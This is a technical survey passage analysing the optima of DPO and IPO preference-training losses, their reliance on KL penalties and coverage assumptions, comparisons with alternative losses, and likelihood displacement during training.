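With one label per pair, the only other possible pattern is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Azar and colleagues mention this dataset but concentrate on the consistent one. In a cycle, the three relative margins add to zero and the loss is lowest when each is zero, so the optimal policy is the reference for every β. In both datasets, the optimum depends on the pattern of labels and not on β.

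The paper also claims the converse, that DPO drives the probability of a response to zero if it never wins a comparison. The dataset printed for this experiment does not support the claim, because its only pairs are A over B and B over A, and neither contains C. The DPO loss then depends only on the difference between A's score and B's, so C's score gets no gradient. The gradients on the other two scores are equal and opposite, and both are zero when A and B have the same odds as under the reference. If training starts from the reference, C therefore keeps its original probability.

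The claim does hold for a response that appears in the data and always loses. Suppose we add the label A over C to the two contradictory ones. C's score, s_C, now enters the loss through a single term,

−log σ(β[s_A − s_C − reference margin])

The term falls whenever s_C falls, and no other term pushes s_C back up. The total loss can approach its lowest value only if this term goes to zero, which requires the ratio of C's probability to A's to go to zero. With the earlier reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the optimum is (0.625, 0.375, 0) for every β. A and B keep their reference odds because their labels conflict, while a single label drives C's probability to zero.

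Azar and colleagues argue that responses that never win are much more common in practice than a response that beats all others, because a small dataset drawn from a huge set of responses will include many of them. In a typical language-model dataset, nearly every rejected response appears only once, so it never wins.

### Optima that abandon the preferred responses

The margin can be infinite even when the preferred response is unlikely. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and every response has its own adjustable parameter. They prove that, for any β > 0, a policy is a global minimiser of the DPO loss exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero. The preferred responses' probabilities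 can be arbitrarily small, so a minimiser can put almost all its probability on responses outside the dataset.

For example, suppose a prompt has five responses, A to E, each with a reference probability of 0.2. The preference data rank A above B and C above D, and do not include E. One policy gives A and C about 0.5 each, and B and D about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ each. Another gives A and C only 10⁻⁶ each, B and D 10⁻⁶⁰ each, and nearly all the probability to E. Both policies have relative margins of 124 nats and the same loss, 0.000004 at β = 0.1, but the second almost never produces a preferred response. A larger β changes how quickly training approaches such policies but does not exclude them.

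Giving each response its own parameter is unrealistic, since a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Fisch and colleagues therefore also analyse a model with shared parameters, a "bag of words" that chooses each word independently. The problem persists in this model. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three words, "good", "bad" and "film", which start with equal probabilities, and the dataset prefers "good film" to "bad film". DPO raises the score of "good", lowers that of "bad" by the same amount and leaves that of "film" unchanged. The probability of "good film" first rises from 0.11 to about 0.16, but it has fallen to 0.007 by the time the relative margin reaches 10 nats. At that point the model answers "good good" 99% of the time.

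A margin of 10 nats is still below the target for p = 0.8 at β = 0.1, so in this model, collecting enough labels to make the target finite would not prevent the failure unless β were also larger. Real language models are far more flexible than a bag of words, but researchers have observed the probability of preferred responses falling in them too.

### How far real runs go

One objection to these results is that nobody trains to the optimum, and Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a way to limit the overfitting. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) measures in detail where finite runs end. He trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for six passes through NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference dataset, using plain gradient descent on small added matrices instead of the full weights. The table shows part of his sweep over β,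 measured on held-out pairs. The implied preference is σ(βm) at the mean margin, calculated here from his figures.

| β | Mean relative margin (nats) | Implied preference | KL(π‖π_ref) per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16.2 | 0.50 | 0.042 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 21.9 | 0.84 | 0.066 |
| 0.3 | 12.3 | 0.98 | 0.010 |

All the margins are finite, and at small β the implied preferences are far from certain. From β = 0.0025 upwards, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as users of DPO expect, and raising β to 0.3 cuts the divergence a hundredfold. The three-response experiment therefore understates how much β matters in an ordinary run.

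The effect of β in these runs comes from saturation, however. Kruzhilov models a run as stopping when the gradient on a pair falls below some tolerance ε, which happens at a margin of

(1/β) log(β/ε − 1)

When β is large, the gradient falls below the tolerance ε at a small margin. When β is below 2ε, the gradient is under the tolerance from the start and the model hardly moves, which explains the first row of the table. The margin at which the gradient reaches the tolerance is largest when β ≈ 4.6ε. Since ε depends on the learning rate, the length of the run and the noise in the gradients, the same β can keep a model close to the reference in one run and let it move far away in another.

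A small learning rate has the same limitation as early stopping: it reduces how far the policy moves during a run but doesn't change the solution it moves toward. In the single-pair calculation with β = 0.1, halving the learning rate halves the margin early in training but makes little difference late in training, when a margin that would have reached 69 nats still reaches 62.

Early stopping also needs a signal for when to stop, and the DPO loss is a poor one because it depends on β and the margin only through their product. Kruzhilov compared two runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. One run had twice the β and half the learning rate of the other. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by about 14 percentage points.

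The margin can also mislead. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) evaluates 16 DPO configurations for agents that use software tools, and finds that the margin can be high even when correct responses have become less likely than under the reference. Checking that the preferred responses' implicit reward was positive was a better way to choose a checkpoint. Even with a good signal, no single stopping point suits every pair. In Fisch and colleagues' bag-of-words model, the preferred response loses probability fastest when it closely resembles the rejected one, so stopping early enough to protect such pairs leaves pairs with less similar responses underfitted.

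### Smoothing across prompts

A stronger reply is that a language model fits the labels jointly. If many similar prompts have similar pairs of responses, and 80% of their labels favour one kind of response, a model that cannot distinguish the cases fits them best by predicting an 80% preference for that kind. The margin target is then finite even though each pair has only one label.

How well this works depends largely on how often the model sees the same data. During the first pass, every pair is new, so each gradient is a fresh sample from the population of prompts and labels, where disagreement keeps the target finite. Repeated passes let the model memorise individual labels. The gap in GPT-2 Medium grew from 11.7 to 128.6 over 1,000 passes through only 100 pairs, conditions that strongly favour memorisation. Kruzhilov's runs, with six passes, ended with much less certain predictions on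 held-out pairs at most values of β, although margins on the training pairs may have been larger.

Smoothing cannot help when the labels really are deterministic. For example, a correct answer to an arithmetic problem is always preferred to a wrong one. And if a single AI judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, more labels from that judge add no disagreement. In such cases the population target for the margin is itself infinite, and only the limits of the model and its training keep the learned margin finite.

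### Does a separate reward model help?

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust to this problem than DPO, although both start from the same labels, because RLHF's reward model is underfitted. Fitting unanimous pairs perfectly would require an infinite gap between their rewards in RLHF too, but in practice regularisation keeps the gap finite, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO loses this protection because it trains no separate reward model.

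The explanation is plausible, but the protection comes from limiting the reward model's training and then freezing its scores. The reward-model loss does not provide it, because that loss has the same form as the DPO loss and the same infinite optimum on separable data. If the reward model stops with a difference of 3 between two responses, the optimal relative margin is 30 nats at β = 0.1, 3 nats at β = 1 and 0.3 nats at β = 10, however long the policy trains. In DPO the implicit reward keeps growing as the policy trains, so the stopping point affects both the reward and the distance from the reference.

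Fisch and colleagues turn this idea into a training method called distillation. They first train a reward model, then train the policy so that β times the relative margin matches the difference between the two responses' scores. The target is finite as long as the scores are. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a policy trained this way beat the supervised model in 65.6% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO, and the two methods tied in direct comparison. Distillation helped more on summarisation data in which the researchers had distorted the link between length and preference. It clearly outperformed DPO when longer summaries were preferred in no more than half of the training comparisons.

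These results only weakly support the underfitting explanation. Distillation replaces the infinite target with a finite one, but it also adds a reward model that may generalise better, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. The near-tie on ordinary data suggests that the infinite target does little harm when researchers tune β and select checkpoints on validation data, as Fisch and colleagues did for DPO.

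Other remedies change the loss so that its optimum is finite. Fisch and colleagues show, in a simplified analysis of one pair, that this can be done by adding a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), which is infinite if π gives zero probability to a response that π_ref can produce. In their experiments, this version of DPO did no better than distillation. Label smoothing treats every label as possibly wrong, which keeps p below 1. Azar and colleagues' Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) replaces the log-odds with a bounded target.

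## What does IPO change, and does its penalty hold?

IPO keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward used in RLHF and DPO, which is measured in log-odds and has no upper limit, with the probability of winning a comparison. Because this probability cannot exceed 1, a large enough β always keeps the optimal policy near the reference. IPO also does not need the Bradley-Terry model, but it makes its own assumptions about where the response pairs come from. Researchers have had trouble finding an advantage over DPO in language models.

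### One objective for both methods

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective that they call ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi):

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a response from the policy, y′ is a competing response from the data distribution μ, and Ψ, which can be any non-decreasing function, sets how much each level of preference counts. The objective contains no reward.

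When Ψ is the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)], the Bradley-Terry model gives r(y) − r(y′) as the log-odds that y is preferred to y′. Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so ΨPO becomes the KL-regularised objective of RLHF, which has the same optimum as DPO.

IPO takes Ψ to be the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The average over opponents is then the win rate of y, written w(y) here: the probability that a person prefers y to a random response from μ. The win rate plays the part of the reward, so the earlier formula for the optimal policy carries over:

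π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β) / Z

The relative margin between two responses at this optimum is [w(y) − w(y′)]/β. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1/β. The KL penalty, β KL(π*‖π_ref), cannot exceed the optimal policy's gain in average win rate over the reference. That gain is less than 1, so KL(π*‖π_ref) stays below 1/β however certain the preferences are. This limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.1 nats at β = 10.

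In the running example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Their win rates against opponents sampled from the reference are 0.355, 0.569 and 0.760.

| Optimal policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.427 | 0.317 | 0.256 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.176 | 0.789 |

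The same β is a much stronger penalty in IPO than in DPO, because differences in win rate are smaller than differences in reward. Here IPO needs a β of about 0.1 to move as far from the reference policy as DPO does at 0.5.

The bounded scale barely distinguishes a response that loses 99% of its comparisons from one that loses 99.99%, even if the first is only dull and the second is dangerous. Log-odds would give the two clearly different scores.

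### From win rates to single labels

A preference dataset does not contain win rates. It usually contains one label for each pair. To get from one to the other, write u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that the relative margin between y and y′ is u(y) − u(y′). The optimal policy is the one whose margins all match the differences in win rate, so it minimises

average of (u(y) − u(y′) − [w(y) − w(y′)]/β)²

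over pairs from μ. Azar and colleagues replace the unknown w(y) − w(y′) with the label I, which is 1 if the labeller prefers y and 0 otherwise:

average of (u(y) − u(y′) − I/β)²

This replacement is wrong for any single pair. If y beats y′ 80% of the time, the label averages 0.8, while the two responses' win rates might differ by only 0.3. But the errors cancel by symmetry over the whole distribution of pairs.

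Expanding both squares shows that, apart from constants, the two losses differ only in the term that multiplies the margin by the target. So we only need to compare the averages of [u(y) − u(y′)]I and [u(y) − u(y′)][w(y) − w(y′)].

In the expression with labels, the label's average over opponents for a fixed y is w(y), so the first part is the average of u(y)w(y). For a fixed y′, the label is 1 whenever y′ loses, which has probability 1 − w(y′), so the second part is the average of u(y′)[1 − w(y′)]. Both responses come from the same distribution, so we can rename y′ as y in the second part, and the difference between the parts is the average of u(y)[2w(y) − 1]. The expression with win rates equals the same average, because y and y′ are independent and the average win rate of μ against itself is ½.

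Each labelled pair then enters the loss twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. If m is the relative margin of the preferred response over the rejected one, the average of the two squared errors is

½[(m − 1/β)² + m²] = (m − 1/(2β))² + a constant

The IPO loss for a pair with margin m is (m − 1/(2β))². It pulls every observed margin towards 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. It therefore lowers margins above that target, whereas the DPO loss on a single labelled pair always pushes the margin up.

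### The penalty at work

Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under both π_ref and μ, and everyone prefers the first. Half the draws from μ match the response being scored, and each match counts as half a win, so the first response has a win rate of 0.75 and the second 0.25. The margin under IPO is therefore 1/(2β). IPO's optimum gives the preferred response probability σ(1/(2β)), while DPO's gives it probability 1 at every β.

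If only a fraction p of people prefer the first response, the targets 1/(2β) and −1/(2β) average to a margin of (2p − 1)/(2β).

| β | Margin, p = 0.8 (nats) | Preferred response's probability | Margin, p = 1 (nats) | Preferred response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.953 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.507 | 0.05 | 0.512 |

With IPO, the model still ends up nearly certain at β = 0.1, but unlike in DPO, raising β changes the optimum. Small errors in p also matter less. Going from 99% agreement to unanimity at β = 0.1 moves IPO's target from 4.9 to 5 nats, while DPO's goes from 46 nats to infinity.

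With more than two responses, the targets can conflict. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in the dataset on which DPO put all the probability on A for every β. IPO's target margin is 1/(2β) for all three pairs, but A's margin over C has to equal the sum of the other two. At β = 0.1, the least-squares compromise is 3.3 nats for A over B and for B over C, and 6.7 for A over C. Starting from a uniform reference, A's optimal probability is 0.964 at β = 0.1, 0.448 at β = 1 and 0.345 at β = 10. In Azar and colleagues' experiments on this dataset, IPO likewise avoided a deterministic policy when β was large.

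### What IPO takes for granted

The symmetry argument assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from one distribution. Many datasets instead pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, or the best of several samples with the worst. The loss still has a minimum, but the labels no longer average out to win rates against a common set of responses. Each response's score then depends on which responses it was paired with, and on their scores.

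Suppose one model always writes C, and another writes A or B equally often. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, and prefer each to C 90% of the time. If every pair contains one response from each model, A and B are compared only with C. At β = 0.1, IPO then gives A and B each a margin of 4 nats over C, and therefore no margin over each other. If both responses were instead drawn independently from the two models' pooled output, A would also be compared with B, and IPO would give A a margin of 2 nats over B.

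DPO does not make this assumption, because under the Bradley-Terry model its target margins do not depend on where the pairs come from. IPO thus replaces an assumption about how people choose with one about how engineers collect the pairs, which engineers can at least control.

Azar and colleagues also assume that μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses, and prove that the IPO loss then has a single minimum. They give an example with three responses where this assumption fails. The reference is uniform over all three, but μ produces only the first two, each half the time. The loss then constrains only the ratio between those two probabilities, so infinitely many policies minimise it, as with DPO when the data omit a response. A minimiser can put nearly all its probability on the missing response. The divergence is larger the less likely that response is under the reference,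 so it can exceed the upper bound of 1/β.

IPO also assumes that every labelled pair should have the same target margin, 1/(2β), whether the rejected answer contains a misplaced comma or a dangerous mistake. In Bradley-Terry terms, this target corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5, or a 62% probability that the chosen answer is preferred. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises the uniform target for amplifying the signal on pairs of nearly equal quality and damping it on pairs that differ widely. The criticism is strongest when a model can fit each pair separately. When what the model learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs, conflicting labels on close calls pull their margins towards zero, while clear-cut pairs keep larger margins.

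### The choice of opponents

IPO scores each response by its win rate against opponents drawn from μ, so its optimum depends on μ even with unlimited data. In the running example the effect is slight. Drawing opponents uniformly instead of from the reference changes the optimum at β = 0.1 from (0.034, 0.176, 0.789) to (0.034, 0.158, 0.808).

With other preferences, the choice of μ can change which response ranks first. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. If all three are equally common as opponents, B has the highest win rate (0.617, against 0.567 for A) because it beats C so often. If 80% of opponents are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, A has the highest win rate (0.520, against 0.465 for B).

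Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when such reversals can happen. IPO ranks the responses correctly for every μ that covers them all if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A's lead over C is at least as large as either of the other two leads. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition. Without it, no fixed μ works for every pattern of preferences, although for any pattern in which one response beats all the others, some μ puts that response first. The distributions in their proof favour better responses, as a well-trained model would. However, under some further conditions, a μ tilted towards the best responses also widens the gaps between them and so reduces variety.

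The opponents can also come from the model being trained. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) report that Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that minimising the IPO loss on such data is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. A Nash equilibrium here is a policy that is a best reply to itself. Wei and colleagues add comparisons of cost and adapt IPO to maximise the win rate while keeping the cost preference within a limit.

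### An example in which DPO and IPO disagreed

Azar and colleagues' last experiment compares four responses. The table shows how often the response in each row beats the one in each column. The last column averages the others to give each response's win rate when all four are equally common as opponents.

| Response | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
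| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a preference cycle, and response 4 beats each of them 75% of the time. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO favoured response 4 and DPO favoured response 1. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to response 1's 99% win rate over response 2, which carries far more weight when preferences are measured in log-odds than in probabilities.

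This explanation does not fit the exact optimum. When both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives each response a predicted win rate equal to its observed one. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the fit ranks responses by win rate, as IPO does. With the probabilities in the table and equally common opponents, DPO's optimum also puts response 4 first. The reported choice of response 1 must come from something else in the run, perhaps an uneven sample of pairs. DPO's optimum is more concentrated than IPO's, giving response 4 a probability of more than 0.999, compared with 0.78 under IPO.

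### Other losses with a finite target

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place DPO and IPO in one family. They treat predicting a preference label as binary classification and apply a convex function to β times the relative margin. Each classic classification loss then gives a preference-training method. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives the core of SLiC, an earlier method.

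The optimal margin for each loss shows which losses share DPO's problem. The table uses β = 0.1 and includes two versions of DPO designed for noisy labels, both with an assumed error rate ε of 0.1.

| Loss on a margin m | Optimal margin, all labels agree (nats) | Optimal margin, 80% agree (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO): −log σ(βm) | infinite | 13.9 |
| Exponential: exp(−βm) | infinite | 6.9 |
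| Hinge (SLiC): max(0, 1 − βm) | any from 10 upwards | 10 |
| Truncated squared: max(0, 1 − βm)² | any from 10 upwards | 6 |
| Squared (IPO): (m − 1/(2β))² | 5 | 3 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| Robust DPO | infinite | 19.5 |

The hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin reaches 1/β, so training stops there even though larger margins would give the same loss. Its target depends on which response most people prefer, but not on the size of that majority. IPO's target does depend on the size of the majority, and it is unique even when the preference is unanimous.

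Label smoothing is the smallest change to DPO that makes the target finite. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described it in a 2023 note on noisy preferences. The loss treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε:

−(1 − ε) log σ(βm) − ε log σ(−βm)

With label smoothing at rate ε, the DPO loss on a unanimous pair is minimised at a margin of (1/β) log[(1 − ε)/ε]. This margin shrinks as β grows, so the penalty works again, but it is larger than IPO's for any plausible error rate. Matching IPO's margin of 5 nats at β = 0.1 would require assuming that 38% of the labels are wrong (ε = 0.38).

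Robust DPO also assumes that a fraction ε of labels are wrong, but it tries to correct for them by adjusting the loss so that its average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones. This moves the optimum further from the reference. If 80% of the observed labels agree and a tenth of all labels are flipped, the true agreement must be 87.5%, and the target rises from 13.9 to 19.5 nats. If the observed agreement exceeds 90%, the adjusted loss has no minimum. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, calls the setting for robust DPO's error rate "label_smoothing". Increasing it makes the targets larger, the opposite of what label smoothing does in Mitchell's version.

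### A squared penalty is not a KL penalty

Tang and colleagues also examine what restrains the policy when the loss contains no KL term. Close to the reference, where margins are small, any smooth loss in their family is approximately

a constant − a × (average margin) + b × (average squared margin)

for some positive a and b. The middle term increases the preferred response's lead, and the last term holds every margin near zero. For IPO the formula is exact. All these methods therefore begin by behaving like IPO with some value of β, and they differ only further out.

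The squared term measures the policy's distance from the reference on pairs drawn from μ. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) has the same squared form, but with responses drawn from the policy. Both penalties are lowest when the policy equals the reference, but reducing one does not always reduce the other. In a small example with mixtures of normal distributions, the squared penalty has several local minima, some far from the reference.

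They then tracked both quantities while training summarisation models with the squared loss. At large β, the two rose and fell together. At small β, the squared penalty grew quickly and the KL divergence became hard to predict from it. Even where the correlation was good, the squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30, so a small change in the penalty could mean a large change in the divergence. IPO's β therefore controls the margins on the training pairs directly and the KL divergence only indirectly.

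A further test used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgement. For every loss, summary quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. All the losses reached about the same peak quality at about the same divergence, but the squared loss did so at a β of about 0.5 on IPO's scale and most of the others at about 10. Choosing a finite target therefore changed the best setting of β but did little to improve the best model.

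### Adding or averaging over tokens

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a handful of responses that were not made up of tokens. With real text, an engineer has to choose whether to sum the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, as the derivation requires, or average them. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, point out that the IPO paper does not discuss this choice and that Hugging Face's implementation at the time used the average.

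The meaning of β in IPO depends on whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged over tokens. If both responses have L tokens, averaging divides the margin by L, so the summed margin has to reach L/(2β) to meet the target. For responses of 500 tokens at β = 0.1, that is 2,500 nats instead of 5. Averaging with a given β therefore sets the same target as summing with β/L. Hugging Face's documentation equates its β for IPO with the penalty strength in the original paper, but the two agree only if the log-probabilities are summed.

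Grinsztajn and colleagues compared the summed and averaged forms by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to summarise Reddit posts and scoring the summaries with a reward model. The best β for IPO was 0.01 with sums and 0.3 with averages, and for DPO it was 0.1 and 3. Both increases are thirtyfold, and 30 is close to the number of tokens in a short summary. At their best settings, the summed and averaged versions ended with similar rewards. Averaging gave higher rewards for a given length during the first one and a half passes through the data, but later its summaries were more likely to end in endless punctuation.

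The symmetry argument still holds when the log-ratio is averaged over tokens, because each average still depends on only one response. But averaging changes the objective. Grinsztajn and colleagues show that the penalty then applies to versions of the policy and the reference in which each response's probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. When the two responses differ in length, no single β makes the summed and averaged forms equivalent, so a β reported for IPO is hard to interpret without knowing which form the software used.

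### IPO and DPO in language models

Recent comparisons find little difference between the two methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, changing only the loss. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model size (parameters) | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 34.5 |
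| 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 81.4 |

IPO leads at the two smaller sizes and DPO at the largest. Li also trained DPO and 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. The alternatives included IPO, the hinge loss, DPO with label smoothing and robust DPO. None beat DPO by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons. But Li used β = 0.1 throughout, and Tang and colleagues show that different losses need different values, so this setting may suit some losses better than others.

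Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each method separately, with at least six values of β and four learning rates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge 500 of the results. IPO's summaries won 91.4% of comparisons and DPO's won 91.2%. In three tests of Mistral 7B on general instructions, IPO scored highest of eight methods on one, the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2. SimPO led on another benchmark, ArenaHard. The larger difference in their results was between losses that compare the two responses in a pair, as DPO and IPO do, and losses that score each response on its own.

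With a tuned β and learning rate, DPO usually stops well short of its infinite target, which makes the near-tie less surprising. IPO's finite target should matter most when a model trains many times on the same unanimous labels, which neither comparison was designed to test.

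## Do DPO and IPO keep the model close to the reference outside the training pairs?

The DPO and IPO losses do not by themselves keep the model close to the reference outside the training pairs, because they depend only on the responses in the dataset. The KL penalty instead averages over responses sampled from the model. A model can match the target margin on every pair while most of its probability moves to responses that no labeller has compared and that the reference would almost never give. Language models do drift this way during DPO training, and the drift is sometimes harmful. RLHF can penalise it, but even an exactly enforced KL penalty lets the probability of individual responses change greatly.

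### Exact margins with the wrong policy

When the data compare only A with B, the DPO loss does not determine how much probability goes to a third response, C. The rarer C is under the reference, the further this can move the model from it. Suppose the reference gives A and B almost half of the probability each and C almost none, and 73% of the labels favour B. At β = 1, a policy that gives A 0.269 and B 0.731 has the target margin, and its KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.11 nats. Dividing both probabilities by ten and giving the remaining 90% to C leaves the loss unchanged but sharply increases the divergence.

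| Reference probability of C | KL(π‖π_ref) when C gets 0.9 (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.9 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 18.3 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 82.6 |
| 0 | infinite |

At β = 1, a KL penalty would subtract between 6 and 83 units of reward for this move, or rule it out. IPO, like DPO, does not penalise the move.

### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turns this gap into a formal difference between DPO and RLHF in terms of coverage, which is how well the compared responses represent those the trained model may produce. The paper assumes the pairs come from the reference, so the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) measures how under-represented a response is.

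Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that this ratio is at most C_glo for every policy under consideration, every prompt and every response. Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies whose average KL(π‖π_ref) is at most some ε, and the constant C_ε may depend on ε.

Global coverage is a strong assumption. If the policies include one that always gives a particular response, C_glo must be at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one of them has a reference probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less. A language model may therefore satisfy global coverage formally, but with a constant too large to give a useful bound.

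To show what happens without global coverage, Song and colleagues generously assume that DPO's implicit reward, including the constant that comparisons cannot determine, is close to the true reward on average over the reference's responses. Suppose the reference produces only A and B, β is 0.1, and both implicit rewards are too low by 0.01. Both probabilities are then lower than in the optimal policy by a factor of e^(−0.1), or about 10%, and the missing 10% goes to C, a response the reference never produces. The KL divergence from the reference is therefore infinite, and the KL-regularised objective is minus infinity. The margin between A and B is still exact because the two errors are equal.

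Their example for IPO resembles the one from Azar and colleagues in which the data omit a response, except that here the reference policy omits it too. The data and the reference therefore cover the same responses, as IPO's derivation requires, but the trained policy can still produce a response that neither covers.

RLHF behaves differently if its learned reward stays between −R′ and R′. The reference itself pays no penalty, so the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective must gain at least as much reward over the reference as it pays in penalty. The gain cannot exceed 2R′, which gives

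KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, and the optimal policy never produces C.

Song and colleagues use these results to bound how far each method falls short of the optimal objective. If the root-mean-square error of the reward on the reference's responses is δ, the shortfall is at most of order C_glo δ for DPO and C_ε δ for RLHF, with ε = 2R′/β. The local constant C_ε never exceeds the global constant C_glo, so RLHF's bound is never looser than DPO's and can be much tighter.

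The comparison assumes a bound on the learned reward in RLHF but not on the implicit reward in DPO. Song and colleagues justify this by noting that engineers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, whereas a language model's log-ratios have no natural limit. If a method kept β log(π/π_ref) below R′ for every response, its KL divergence from the reference would also be at most R′/β. The RLHF bound also applies to the exact optimum, which a real PPO run may not reach.

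Song and colleagues also describe a 2024 comparison in which Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed better than DPO. Xu and colleagues argued that this was because RLHF's solutions are a subset of DPO's, and they constructed a case in which a DPO solution produces a response that RLHF never would. This case requires deterministic preferences and arbitrarily large errors in the implicit reward, but the examples with A, B and C above require neither.

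### Does a softmax model escape the problem?

A language model's softmax output never gives a response exactly zero probability, so the infinite divergences above cannot occur, but the divergence can still be very large. A softmax model can assign a response the reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ shown in the table above, and moving probability to that response adds 83 nats of divergence that the DPO loss does not count.

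Song and colleagues give a second example in which the reference gives every response a nonzero probability. One response has a reference probability of 1/n⁴, and DPO's implicit reward overestimates that response's true reward by n. The squared error, averaged over responses drawn from the reference, is n²/n⁴, or 1/n², so it shrinks as n grows. If n = 100, β = 1 and all the true rewards are equal, the average squared error is only 0.0001. The reference gives the rare response once in 100 million draws, but the policy gives it almost every time. Song and colleagues prove that KL(π_ref‖π) grows without limit in such cases, and here it is 82 nats. For the same policy, KL(π‖π_ref) is 18 nats and also grows without limit, but only as 4 log n.

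A better objection is that these results prove only that a bad policy can have a low loss, without showing that training would reach one. Training starts at the reference and changes weights that all the responses share, so the practical question is which responses gain probability from those changes.

### Where the probability goes during training

By 2024 several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The margin between them still grows because the rejected response's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

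Others had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. They trained three small models with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens and then with DPO, repeating each experiment with ten different prompts. The table gives some of their averages, measured where the preferred token's probability had fallen furthest.

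| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
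| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

The change from "Yes" to another spelling of "yes" is harmless, but the change from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer, even though every update trained the model to prefer "No". Razin and colleagues report similar findings with IPO, so a finite target margin does not prevent displacement.

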